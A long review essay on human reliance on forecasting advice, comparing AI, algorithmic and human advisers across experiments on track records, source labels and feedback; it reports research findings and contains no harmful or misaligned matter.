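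For the crossed experiments, Önkal and colleagues averaged only the final forecasts that fell between the first forecast and the advice. This excluded about 11% of the students' forecasts and 28% of the professionals', some of which were extreme. The averages from the first two experiments include such forecasts, so they are not directly comparable with those from the crossed experiments.

#### How far the result carries over to AI

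The size of each effect depends on how strong the contrast was. The poor record had five times the error of the good one, and participants could study the record on 12 charts before they saw a summary, while status was given in a single line of text. The researchers did not control how long people spent on the record or the status information, and they acknowledge that more reading about the adviser's status might have given it more influence. The order of events does not explain the record's advantage among students, because the status label was on the screen while they were revising and the record was not.

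Someone choosing between leading AI forecasters will rarely see such a large gap in accuracy. On ForecastBench's market questions in April 2026, the Brier scores of the best AI and the superforecasters differed by only about 0.02. A gap that small, shown as two numbers, might well influence people less than the gap between 2.94% and 14.94% did on a chart. The labels may also differ less, because two established AI companies are closer in status than an analyst and a taxi driver.

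The participants in these experiments also didn't believe they were taking advice from an AI. A statistical procedure generated the forecasts in the record phase, but the labels named only people. The results therefore show that people can use a record when they see one, but not that they would give an AI's record the same weight. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* comes closer to the AI case because it compares advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two. It also varies whether participants receive explicit information about accuracy.

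### How the choice of measure can hide an effect

In the first experiment, the record appears to matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the measure.

| Record shown | Advice shift | Weight of advice | Average change to the forecast price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.42 | 0.44 | 4.4% |
| Poor | 0.18 | 0.42 | 2.9% |
| None | 0.18 | 0.39 | 2.8% |

Weight of advice is the absolute value of the advice shift. If the shop manager starts at 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and lowers her figure to 90, her advice shift is −0.25 but her weight of advice is 0.25. She has moved away from the AI's forecast, yet her change still counts as reliance under weight of advice. The three groups of students did not differ significantly in weight of advice.

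Half the sum of the two averages is the average movement towards the advice, and half their difference is the average movement away from it. Movement away averaged about 0.01 for students who had seen a good record and 0.12 for those who had seen a poor one. Weight of advice added these moves to the total when it should have subtracted them. The names of the measures can also mislead, because some papers, including *In human–machine trust*, use "weight of advice" for the signed version.

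Direction may not be the whole explanation. Students who had seen a good record changed their forecast prices 50% more, regardless of direction, than those who had seen a poor one, but the two groups had nearly the same weight of advice. This suggests that some students in the poor-record group changed their forecasts when the advice was already close to their own, where a small change produces a large ratio. If the manager starts at 100, sees 102 and changes to 106, her score is 3, and a few scores like that can distort an average.

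Researchers who measure the weight of advice often drop cases where the advice was close to the participant's own forecast, and cut the remaining scores off at 0 and 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) did both in a forecasting experiment. After it excluded gaps of less than five units, the average weight of advice was 0.41 for a "personal AI" and 0.44 for a human expert. It also estimated a single weight from the pooled forecasts, which came to 0.55 for the personal AI, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.70. Depending on the method, a reader could conclude that participants stayed closer to their own forecast or moved closer to the AI's. Cutting scores off at zero also makes someone who deliberately moves away from a bad adviser look the same as someone who ignores it.

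Averages can also conceal different kinds of behaviour. Soll and Larrick observed that a mean of 0.3 suggests people blend the two forecasts in that proportion, when they may be using a mixture of strategies. The same mean would result if seven in ten people ignored the advice and three in ten adopted it. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time, even though the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. A better record could therefore increase reliance by leading more people to revise or by leading the same people to revise further. In the students' crossed experiment, it seems to have done at least the first. The students changed 77% of their forecasts for the analyst with a good record and 60% for the taxi driver with a good record, but only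 about 43% after a poor record.

### Stated preferences and actual reliance

Asking people which adviser they trust would be much easier. This would have worked reasonably well in Önkal and colleagues' experiments, because in each case the adviser with the higher rating had also moved people's forecasts further. At the end of the first experiment, students rated the adviser's performance at 4.53 out of 7 after a good record, 3.18 after a poor one and 3.74 with none. In the second, they gave the analyst 4.65 and the taxi driver 3.19.

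People's preferences between types of adviser are a poorer guide to how much they rely on advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, and in the second study they preferred a combination of the two for both subjects. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Persuasiveness depended more on how far the advice was from the person's first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

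Asking people to choose a forecaster can give the opposite result to measuring how they use advice. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, describe such a reversal in earlier research on outcome feedback. When people forecast from a set of cues, they preferred algorithms if they received no feedback and human judgement if they did. Studies in which people forecast the next point in a series found the reverse. But the cue studies asked people to choose between forecasters, as Berkeley Dietvorst's experiments on algorithm aversion did, while the series studies measured how people used advice, so the difference in method could have produced the reversal.

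*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) reports that Logg and Schlund (2024) found people used algorithmic advice more consistently when making real judgements than when answering hypothetical questions. A survey about imagined situations may therefore find more aversion to AI forecasts than users would show in practice.

People may also rate an AI adviser highly and then act no differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Those with an adviser were told truthfully which kind they had. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations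 on each measure, a large difference. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The gap between ratings and behaviour is real, but it is weaker evidence that people ignore an AI they trust. ChatGPT affirmed what the participant was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the human advisers, and people whose adviser agrees with them have little reason to change their decision. The chatbot suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations and the human advisers in 33%, but the average suggestions were almost the same, at £36.70 and £35.90. There is also no correct amount to donate, so participants could not judge the advice by its accuracy. Testing whether greater trust leads to greater reliance on a forecast would require both advisers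 to give the same figure, far enough from the participant's own to leave room for a change.

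## What users go by when they have seen no record

Most people who consult an AI forecaster have not seen its past forecasts, so they have to guess how good it is. When the adviser is human, a job title affects that guess. Önkal and colleagues found that students who had seen no record moved further towards an analyst's forecast than towards a taxi driver's. In experiments that kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source, the label "AI" or "algorithm" sometimes increased people's reliance on a forecast and sometimes reduced it.

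In an early test, reported in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) asked people to forecast stock prices and then showed two groups identical advice. One group believed it came from a human expert, the other that it came from a statistical forecasting method. The advice made both groups' forecasts more accurate, but people discounted it much more when they thought it was statistical.

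In a second experiment, each person received advice from two sources. Two supposed statistical methods had as much influence as two supposed human experts, but when there was one of each, people paid much more attention to the human. Statistical advice had also had less influence than human advice when people had a single adviser.

### More weight for the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). In their main experiments the advice was an average of many people's estimates, so they could truthfully attribute the same figure to other people or to an algorithm. The table gives the average weight of advice, with individual scores cut off at 0 and 1.

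| Task | The human source | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | Participants in a past experiment | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the Billboard Hot 100 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive one person would find another | 48 people in another study | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the man's weight again, mostly students | Another participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
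| Make another visual estimate | One person picked at random from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight participants gave it by 0.10 to 0.16 in every experiment. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the attraction task, and offered a prize for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to advice from people, but participants gave about 0.12 more to advice from the algorithm.

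People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In the last experiment in the table, participants knew that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was one of them. To be accurate, participants should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the one person's and almost all the way towards the average of the 314. They fell short by 0.26 for the person and by 0.66 for the algorithm, even though the algorithm was the better adviser.

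#### Experienced forecasters

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who forecast more often at work. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events of 2016 and 2017: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in a year, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by a set date. The advice on the three events came from a public forecasting tournament and was labelled as coming from either the tournament's forecasters or an algorithm.

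The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted all the advice, however it was labeled, so their results are weak evidence that experience makes people dislike algorithms in particular. Professionals do not always resist advice, however. Those whom Önkal and colleagues later tested on stock prices gave considerable weight even to an analyst with a poor record.

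Logg and colleagues concluded that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate, but the scores covered only three events, too few to show whether the professionals' caution was a mistake in general. The professionals had worse Brier scores than the online participants when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, and about the same scores when it was labeled as human. The advice was also poor on one of the events. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and they came two days before the deadline. Over the three events, the advice had a Brier score of 0.34, worse than answering 50% each time.

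### Why the results conflict

#### Who the human is

The human adviser in Önkal and colleagues' study was an expert, while most of those in Logg and colleagues' experiments were strangers taking part in a study. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) compared the wording of earlier experiments and found that studies reporting aversion to algorithms had usually compared them with a physician, an expert or "a very well qualified person", whereas those reporting appreciation had mostly used other participants.

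They then produced both results themselves by changing only the descriptions. Participants gave a number from 0 to 100 in answer to questions such as what share of a mixed colour was purple, or how many people in a hundred would find one drawing more creative than another. They then saw a suggestion that was always their own answer plus or minus 6 to 9 points, so no source was really better than another.

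The first experiment compared an "Artificial Intelligence System" with another online worker. Both had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. People moved 0.57 of the way towards the AI's suggestion and 0.45 towards the worker's. The second compared an algorithm that combined several workers' answers with a group of experts who had years of experience in art education and creativity. People moved 0.45 of the way towards the algorithm's suggestion and 0.58 towards the experts'.

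A third experiment used six descriptions, and each participant saw one human and one machine.

| Stated source | Average move towards its suggestion |
|---|---|
| A group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 |
| An AI system that scored higher than most participants | 0.61 |
| A computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| An algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 0.51 |
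| A person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| An online worker who scored higher than most participants | 0.41 |

A researcher would have reported algorithm aversion after testing only the experts and the combined algorithm, but algorithm appreciation after testing only the AI system and the online worker. The three humans differed by up to 0.28 and the three machines by only 0.10. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only clear differences were between the experts and the other two humans.

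People moved no further towards the online worker with an above-average score than towards a random person, so the score seems to have had no effect. This is weak evidence, because each description had only about 43 participants, but it suggests that a vague sentence about past performance may have little influence.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Hou and Jung kept only about a third of the people they recruited. They dropped those who failed an attention check and those whose answers moved far past the suggestion or far away from it. They also found that differences in how competent each source seemed statistically accounted for the label's effect. However, participants rated competence after revising their answers, so some may have rated a source highly because they had just followed it.

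Comparing an AI with superforecasters rather than members of the public could reverse the impression of whether people trust AI, because the label "superforecasters" suggests more skill. In Logg and colleagues' last comparison, though, lay participants still favoured the algorithm over tournament forecasters, a fairly strong label, across the four tasks taken together.

#### When the rival is the user's own judgement

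People who turn down an algorithm may simply prefer their own opinion. Logg and colleagues tested this by asking participants to rank US states by the number of airline passengers departing from them. Before estimating, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, and when it was their own, 66% did.

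Their opinion of the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they were more confident in their own estimates than in a stranger's. The fall from 88% to 66% therefore reflects faith in themselves more than doubts about the algorithm. Both figures may be high because the instructions described the algorithm as a sophisticated model by thoughtful analysts, and because participants had not yet formed an estimate to become attached to. A donor who has already settled on 25% may find it harder to hand the decision over.

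In Dietvorst's experiments on algorithm aversion, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those experiments who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent.

Seeing a person and an algorithm side by side is not enough to turn people against the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues let students choose between advice from an algorithm and from another participant, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. In the 2009 experiments, the human in the mixed pair was an expert.

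#### How objective the task seems

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In a short summary, *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that consumers think machines can be logical but lack emotion and intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where people use those abilities.

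Whether a task seems objective depends partly on how it is presented. Boston University's summary of the research describes a test with two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the one that said objective data was the best way to choose a partner.

Other experiments have found little effect of the task. Logg and colleagues' participants favoured the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction. Hou and Jung found no reliable difference between creative and analytical questions. Participants in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions and did not systematically favour the human answers. Hou and Jung suggest that the type of task matters mainly when the human and the machine seem about equally competent, because a large gap in apparent competence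 outweighs its effect.

People may think that answering a forecasting question takes intuition, even when the question has an official resolution and therefore an objective answer. Whether they think so can depend on what the AI concludes. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, AI advice to make an investment had no significant effect on expert investors' evaluations. The investors believed that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot easily put into words, and that AI could not use such knowledge well. They were more willing to accept the AI's advice when it was against investing, and human advice did not produce the same asymmetry. People could therefore be more easily convinced by an AI forecast that a venture will fail than by one that it will succeed.

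### Labels in the age of language models

People may take the word "algorithm" to mean something unlike a modern AI forecaster. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define it, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Few people would describe a chatbot that way, so the older results may not apply to modern AI forecasters.

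*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* comes closest to testing the newer labels on forecasts. Its 69 participants, who took part for a university course, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They got advice from an "enterprise AI" that supposedly belonged to the city, a "personal AI" like the assistants people use at home, and a human expert. The researchers had written all the advice in advance.

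| Source | Pooled weight | 95% interval | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the sources by their pooled weights, and the other measure reverses their order. Everyone also saw the labels in the same order, with two rounds for the enterprise AI, then two for the personal AI, then two for the human expert, on different tasks. Participants learned the outcome after every round, so they had seen how at least four AI forecasts turned out before they reached the human expert. The safest conclusion is that people gave substantial weight to all three sources, including an AI that nobody had presented as official.

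The experiment also shows that people may go without a forecast because it is inconvenient to obtain. In later rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code. Experiments that show everyone the advice do not measure this effect.

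#### Swapping the labels on financial advice

An AI adviser usually writes differently from a human one, so changing the source of advice tends to change the text as well as the label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the two separately in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote advice on eight personal-finance problems in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice, with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

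Without labels, people rated the expert-style text above the AI-style text on eight of ten scales, including trust and willingness to follow it. Correct labels made little difference, but when the AI-style text was wrongly labeled as an expert's, its ratings for overall quality and for how well it suited the situation were 0.47 standard deviations higher than with no label, a moderate difference. Ratings of the expert-style text changed little under other labels.

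*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers on what appears to be the same experiment, finds that the expert label mainly raised people's estimate of how much the source knew. It also reports that an AI assistant's version came first and that the researchers then wrote the other two by hand, so the expert style may have had an advantage because it was written more carefully. Participants only rated advice to somebody else, so the experiment doesn't show how much a label would change a forecast.

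A label may matter most when the reasoning behind the advice is weak. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people the same comments on news stories but varied the stated author. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. On a five-point scale, people rated the logic of these flawed comments 3.35 on average when they were labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 when unlabeled. Ratings of the sound comments hardly varied with the label.

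The human label thus made people more lenient, while people who saw the AI label were about as critical as those who saw no label. People who saw a human label, with or without AI assistance, also spent about three minutes less on the task. If the same thing happens with forecasts, users would judge a badly argued forecast less harshly when it is attributed to a person, but only if they read the argument as well as the number.

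### Acting as if an AI could predict one's own choice

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied how people behave when an AI has supposedly predicted what they will do. Participants played a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory, for real money. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The prediction fixes what is in Box B before she chooses, so taking both boxes always gets her $1 more. But if she believes the AI can predict her choice, she may treat that choice as a sign of what it predicted and take only Box B.

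In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled Box B. In a second study of 601 people, 42% to 45% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random device. Although no AI had predicted anything, the odds of giving up the dollar across the two studies were 3.39 times as high with a supposed AI prediction as with a random device (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70).

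Participants assumed the AI had some skill based on its label alone. They received no information about its accuracy, yet on average they guessed that it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the random device.

That belief does not fully explain their choices. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right with probability *q* whichever option she takes. If she treats her choice as evidence of the prediction, she expects 3*q* dollars from Box B alone and 4 − 3*q* dollars from both boxes, so taking only Box B is better if *q* is above two-thirds. At 62%, she would expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both. Some participants no doubt put the accuracy above two-thirds, but those who took one box and those who took both held similar beliefs on average. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how they reasoned about the prediction.

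Predictions from human experts have this effect too. In a further study, 303 people read stories with the same structure, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. They chose the option equivalent to taking only Box B 11% of the time when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had. As in the 2009 stock-price experiments, an expert had more influence than a machine.

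In five successive rounds of the final study, the supposed AI always predicted one box for half of the 201 participants and always predicted two for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because participants predicted to take two boxes increasingly did so. A system that predicts its users' behaviour can therefore improve its track record without getting better at predicting. This risk is much smaller with storm forecasts, because the forecast does not affect the storm.

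### The maker's name

A comparison between a person and a machine doesn't show people which AI forecaster to choose. The label "AI" does not distinguish FutureSearch from Preseen, though the companies' names might. None of the experiments described here attributes the same forecast to both a famous maker and an unknown one, so they neither support nor contradict Alexander's expectation that a forecasting brand could gain the standing of Nate Silver.

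The closest evidence compares different kinds of machine. Hou and Jung's three machine descriptions did not differ significantly in influence. The names they gave their AI systems, Galaxy II and Supernova ZETA, were invented, so the systems had no reputation. The comparison between enterprise and personal AI varied the system's role, and its result depended on the measure used.

Findings about how people respond to the label "AI" are a poor substitute for findings about how they respond to a specific name, partly because a name can be better evidence of accuracy. In the early Metaculus contests, the name of an entrant's underlying model was better evidence than the label "AI", which applied to the best and worst entrants alike.

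A simple test of whether the maker's name matters would credit the same AI forecast to a well-known company, an unfamiliar one or no named maker, and compare how far participants shift their own forecasts toward it on average. Adding good and poor track records would show whether the name still matters once people have seen results, as the analyst's title still did for the professionals studied by Önkal and colleagues. The test should also let participants choose which system to consult, because a famous name may have its largest effect before anyone has seen a forecast.

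## What users do after seeing an AI forecaster succeed and fail

In the best-known experiments on how people respond to a forecaster's track record, people who had watched a statistical model beat them became less willing to use it. After seeing a system's forecasts succeed and fail, an ideal user would rely on it more if it beat her and less if it didn't.

### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies. Participants forecast real outcomes, then chose whether a human's forecasts or a model's would determine their bonus. In three studies, they played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the applicant's later success as a percentile among classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by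 number of departing airline passengers, a task that Logg and colleagues later reused.

The "algorithm" was a regression model, a fixed formula fitted to past data. It used the same facts as the participants and gave them a single number without an explanation. Its forecasts for the business students were mediocre but better than the participants' forecasts. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual results, against 0.16 for the participants, whose errors were 15% to 29% larger. For airline passengers, the correlations were 0.92 for the model and 0.69 for the participants, and the model's errors were about half as large.

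Before they chose, participants saw different parts of the record. One group saw no results, a second made practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were, a third saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, and a fourth saw both records. The first study had 361 participants and a practice round of 15 applicants. Participants then had to stake all ten official forecasts on either themselves or the model, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

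In all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Judging from the published test statistics, people who saw both forecasters' records bet on the model less often than people who never saw the model's record, by roughly 40 percentage points in the first study, 13 and 15 in the two airline studies, and 23 in the last, where the human forecaster was another participant. Of the 741 people who saw both records, 610 had watched the model beat the human. The difference was still statistically significant when only those 610 were included, except in the smaller airline study. Seeing the human make errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

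The remaining study showed both records to all 206 participants and varied the bonus. The model was least popular when a forecast only had to come within 20 percentiles to earn money. This easier target raised people's confidence in themselves but didn't change their confidence in the model.

### What participants learned from the errors

In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, and people who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. People who had seen their own results rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 for those who had seen none, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

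Some loss of confidence was justified. Participants also estimated how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles of the truth. The true rates can be calculated from the average bonuses, because each forecast that close earned $1, up to $10.

| Results participants had seen | Expected success rate of the model | Expected success rate of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
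| Their own | 48% | 27% |
| The model's | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **True rate** | **18%** | **14%** |

Every group was too optimistic, and seeing the model's results gave people a more accurate view of it. But those who saw only the model's results didn't correct their view of themselves, so they expected to beat the model, and it made sense for them to bet on themselves given that belief. A user who checks an AI's record but never scores her own forecasts can make the same mistake.

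The choices of people who saw both records are harder to defend. On average they expected the model to succeed more often than they would themselves, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Participants gave these estimates after choosing, so some may have raised their estimate for the forecaster they had picked. That could explain why the third group expected to beat the model, but not why people in the fourth group bet against a model they thought was better. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human.

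#### Whether people expect perfection

People may abandon a model because they expected it to be almost perfect. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to get 30.4 of 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6.0. After seeing some of its forecasts, people lowered that estimate to about 15. They had also expected to get 16.7 ranks exactly right themselves, but they got 2.2, and seeing their own results lowered that estimate to about 8. Both estimates fell by about half, so by this measure people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's, although only the model lost supporters.

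Dietvorst and colleagues doubted that a wish for perfect forecasts explained the aversion, because every group they asked thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. Even among people who expected the model to predict more ranks exactly than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Later findings differ on the standard people apply. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found that the aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants were put off when the AI did worse than they expected of a human, but not when it did worse than they had expected of the AI. That comparison is sensible, but it depends on knowing how accurate people are. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes another experiment, in which participants learned that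 an algorithm usually missed their performance goal and kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst's explanation is that people treat human judgement as the default and ask only whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it.

People may also treat a human's errors as temporary. Participants in the 2015 studies thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a person's past errors would be a weaker guide to future errors than a fixed formula's would. But in the study that showed everyone both records, people's average error fell only from 29.1 percentile points during practice to 28.6 afterwards.

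### Good and poor algorithms

The model in the 2015 studies was always better than the participants. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2022) also tested one that was worse. The researchers showed 288 students at Osaka University a year of prices for each of several stocks and asked them to predict the price 30 days later. About half the students had help from a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9%, and the rest had help from a poor one, with an average error of 18.4%. The researchers told the students their algorithm's average error in advance.

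Some students began the main task immediately. Others first practised on ten stocks, where their average error was about 8%, and then saw their results, either alone or alongside the algorithm's. The table shows the average advice shift when students could revise their forecasts freely.

| Experience before the main task | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.52 | 0.47 |
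| Practice, own results shown | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Practice, both sets of results shown | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students moved about halfway towards the algorithm, whether it was good or poor, because they knew its error but not their own. Practice cut their reliance on the poor algorithm by almost two-thirds, while the changes for the good one could be due to chance. Students who had practised could distinguish an algorithm that beat them from one that didn't.

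In a second task, students had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's, as in the 2015 studies. Their average shift towards the good algorithm was 0.62 without practice and 0.48 after they had seen only their own practice results. Tse and colleagues call this difference algorithm aversion, but these students had not yet seen the algorithm make an error. More likely, they had discovered that they were better at the task than they had feared. Students who had also seen the good algorithm's errors had an average shift of 0.55, which gives no sign that the errors discouraged them from using it. They already knew that its average error was about 5%, which may have made its mistakes less surprising.

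Tse and colleagues found that students relied about the right amount on the good algorithm and too much on the poor one. Access to the poor algorithm raised the average error from 6.6% to 7.8% among students who had practised, seen their own results and then had to choose between forecasts. Experiments in which the algorithm is always superior cannot detect this over-reliance, because more reliance always looks better.

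There is less evidence about longer use. Tse and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people screening X-ray images of luggage relied more often on the more accurate automated aids. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people who could adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts were more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. None of these experiments tested a forecaster that performed badly at first and then well, so it is unclear how quickly users would return to a system after its maker fixed its errors.

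### Preferring a riskier forecaster

People may also choose a forecaster that is worse overall because it is occasionally very accurate. In nine studies with 4,820 people, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. People therefore care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slight miss than about the difference between a bad miss and a slightly worse one.

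Suppose an AI's forecast of a shop's weekly sales is always off by 4 units, while the manager's is exactly right in half the weeks and off by 9 in the others. Her average error is 4.5, so the AI is more accurate. But if her annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the AI's forecasts cause 2 units of annoyance a week and her own cause an average of 1.5, so she will prefer her own. Average squared error, the measure used in the Brier score, gives the opposite ranking, with 16 for the AI and 40.5 for her.

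Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. In hard-to-predict domains such as politics and markets, the best forecaster seldom gets close to a perfect answer, and people look for a method that sometimes might. This preference could be even stronger for probabilities, because a forecast of 70% is never exactly right, while a pundit who says 100% is exactly right whenever the event happens.

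### Language models that were always right or always wrong

Unlike a regression model, a language model can produce arguments for its forecasts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chatbot as their adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and in the first two experiments got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend.

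The first four conversations established the model's track record. It was right in all, half or none of them, and in each case it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to its answer. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

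| Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant was sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant was sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on a model that had been right. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no clear effect on reliance, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The third experiment gives the strongest evidence for this comparison because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, while the first two took place at different times.

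In the third experiment, participants had already answered the fifth question correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model always defended the wrong answer. A model with a perfect record persuaded 67% of these participants to give up a correct belief, so the figure does not measure good judgement.

Listening to the model may have been reasonable, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. If a participant whose confident answers are right 55% of the time starts with no idea how accurate the model is, then after seeing it give four right answers, she should expect it to be right about five times in six. When the two disagree, the model then has about an 80% chance of being right, assuming their errors are independent. After four wrong answers, its chance would be about 14%. Following the always-wrong model 21% of the time was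 therefore only slightly excessive, but the 61% in the first experiment was far too high, even for people who were unsure of their own answers.

#### Noticing errors without losing trust

People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the third experiment's first four conversations, participants sided with the model in 81% of disagreements when it defended a true answer and in 48% when it defended a false one. Yet people who had rejected its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one, but then followed the two equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

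Trust started high and fell mainly when people learned of errors. In the first experiment, the model that was right half the time won 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. The always-wrong model fell from 56% to 35%, and the always-right model rose from 80% to 95%. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 with a perfect record won 83% of disagreements at first and 90% at the end, but the planned test found no significant gain. An unplanned comparison that equalised the share of true claims did find a gain, from 74% to 90%. A good record had little room to increase trust because the model was so persuasive from the beginning.

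#### AI advisers and human ones

The fourth experiment also used other participants as advisers. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human. The researchers called both only "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI, so the difference may partly reflect AI's reputation. It also reflects the arguments, because the AI's messages were about four times as long and the human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned to them, often with little knowledge of the subject.

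People sided with an AI in 90% of final disagreements when it had a perfect record, and in 55% when it had been right half the time. They sided with human advisers in 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors therefore reduced the AI's influence more than the human advisers', as in the 2015 studies. But an AI that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right, so people can penalise an AI heavily for its errors and still rely on it too much.

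### Forecasts that resolve months later

Participants in these experiments learned the right answer within minutes. A user who asks an AI one question a week, each resolving in six months, will make about 26 decisions before she learns the first outcome. Until then she is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback, and her initial trust is likely to persist whether or not it is warranted.

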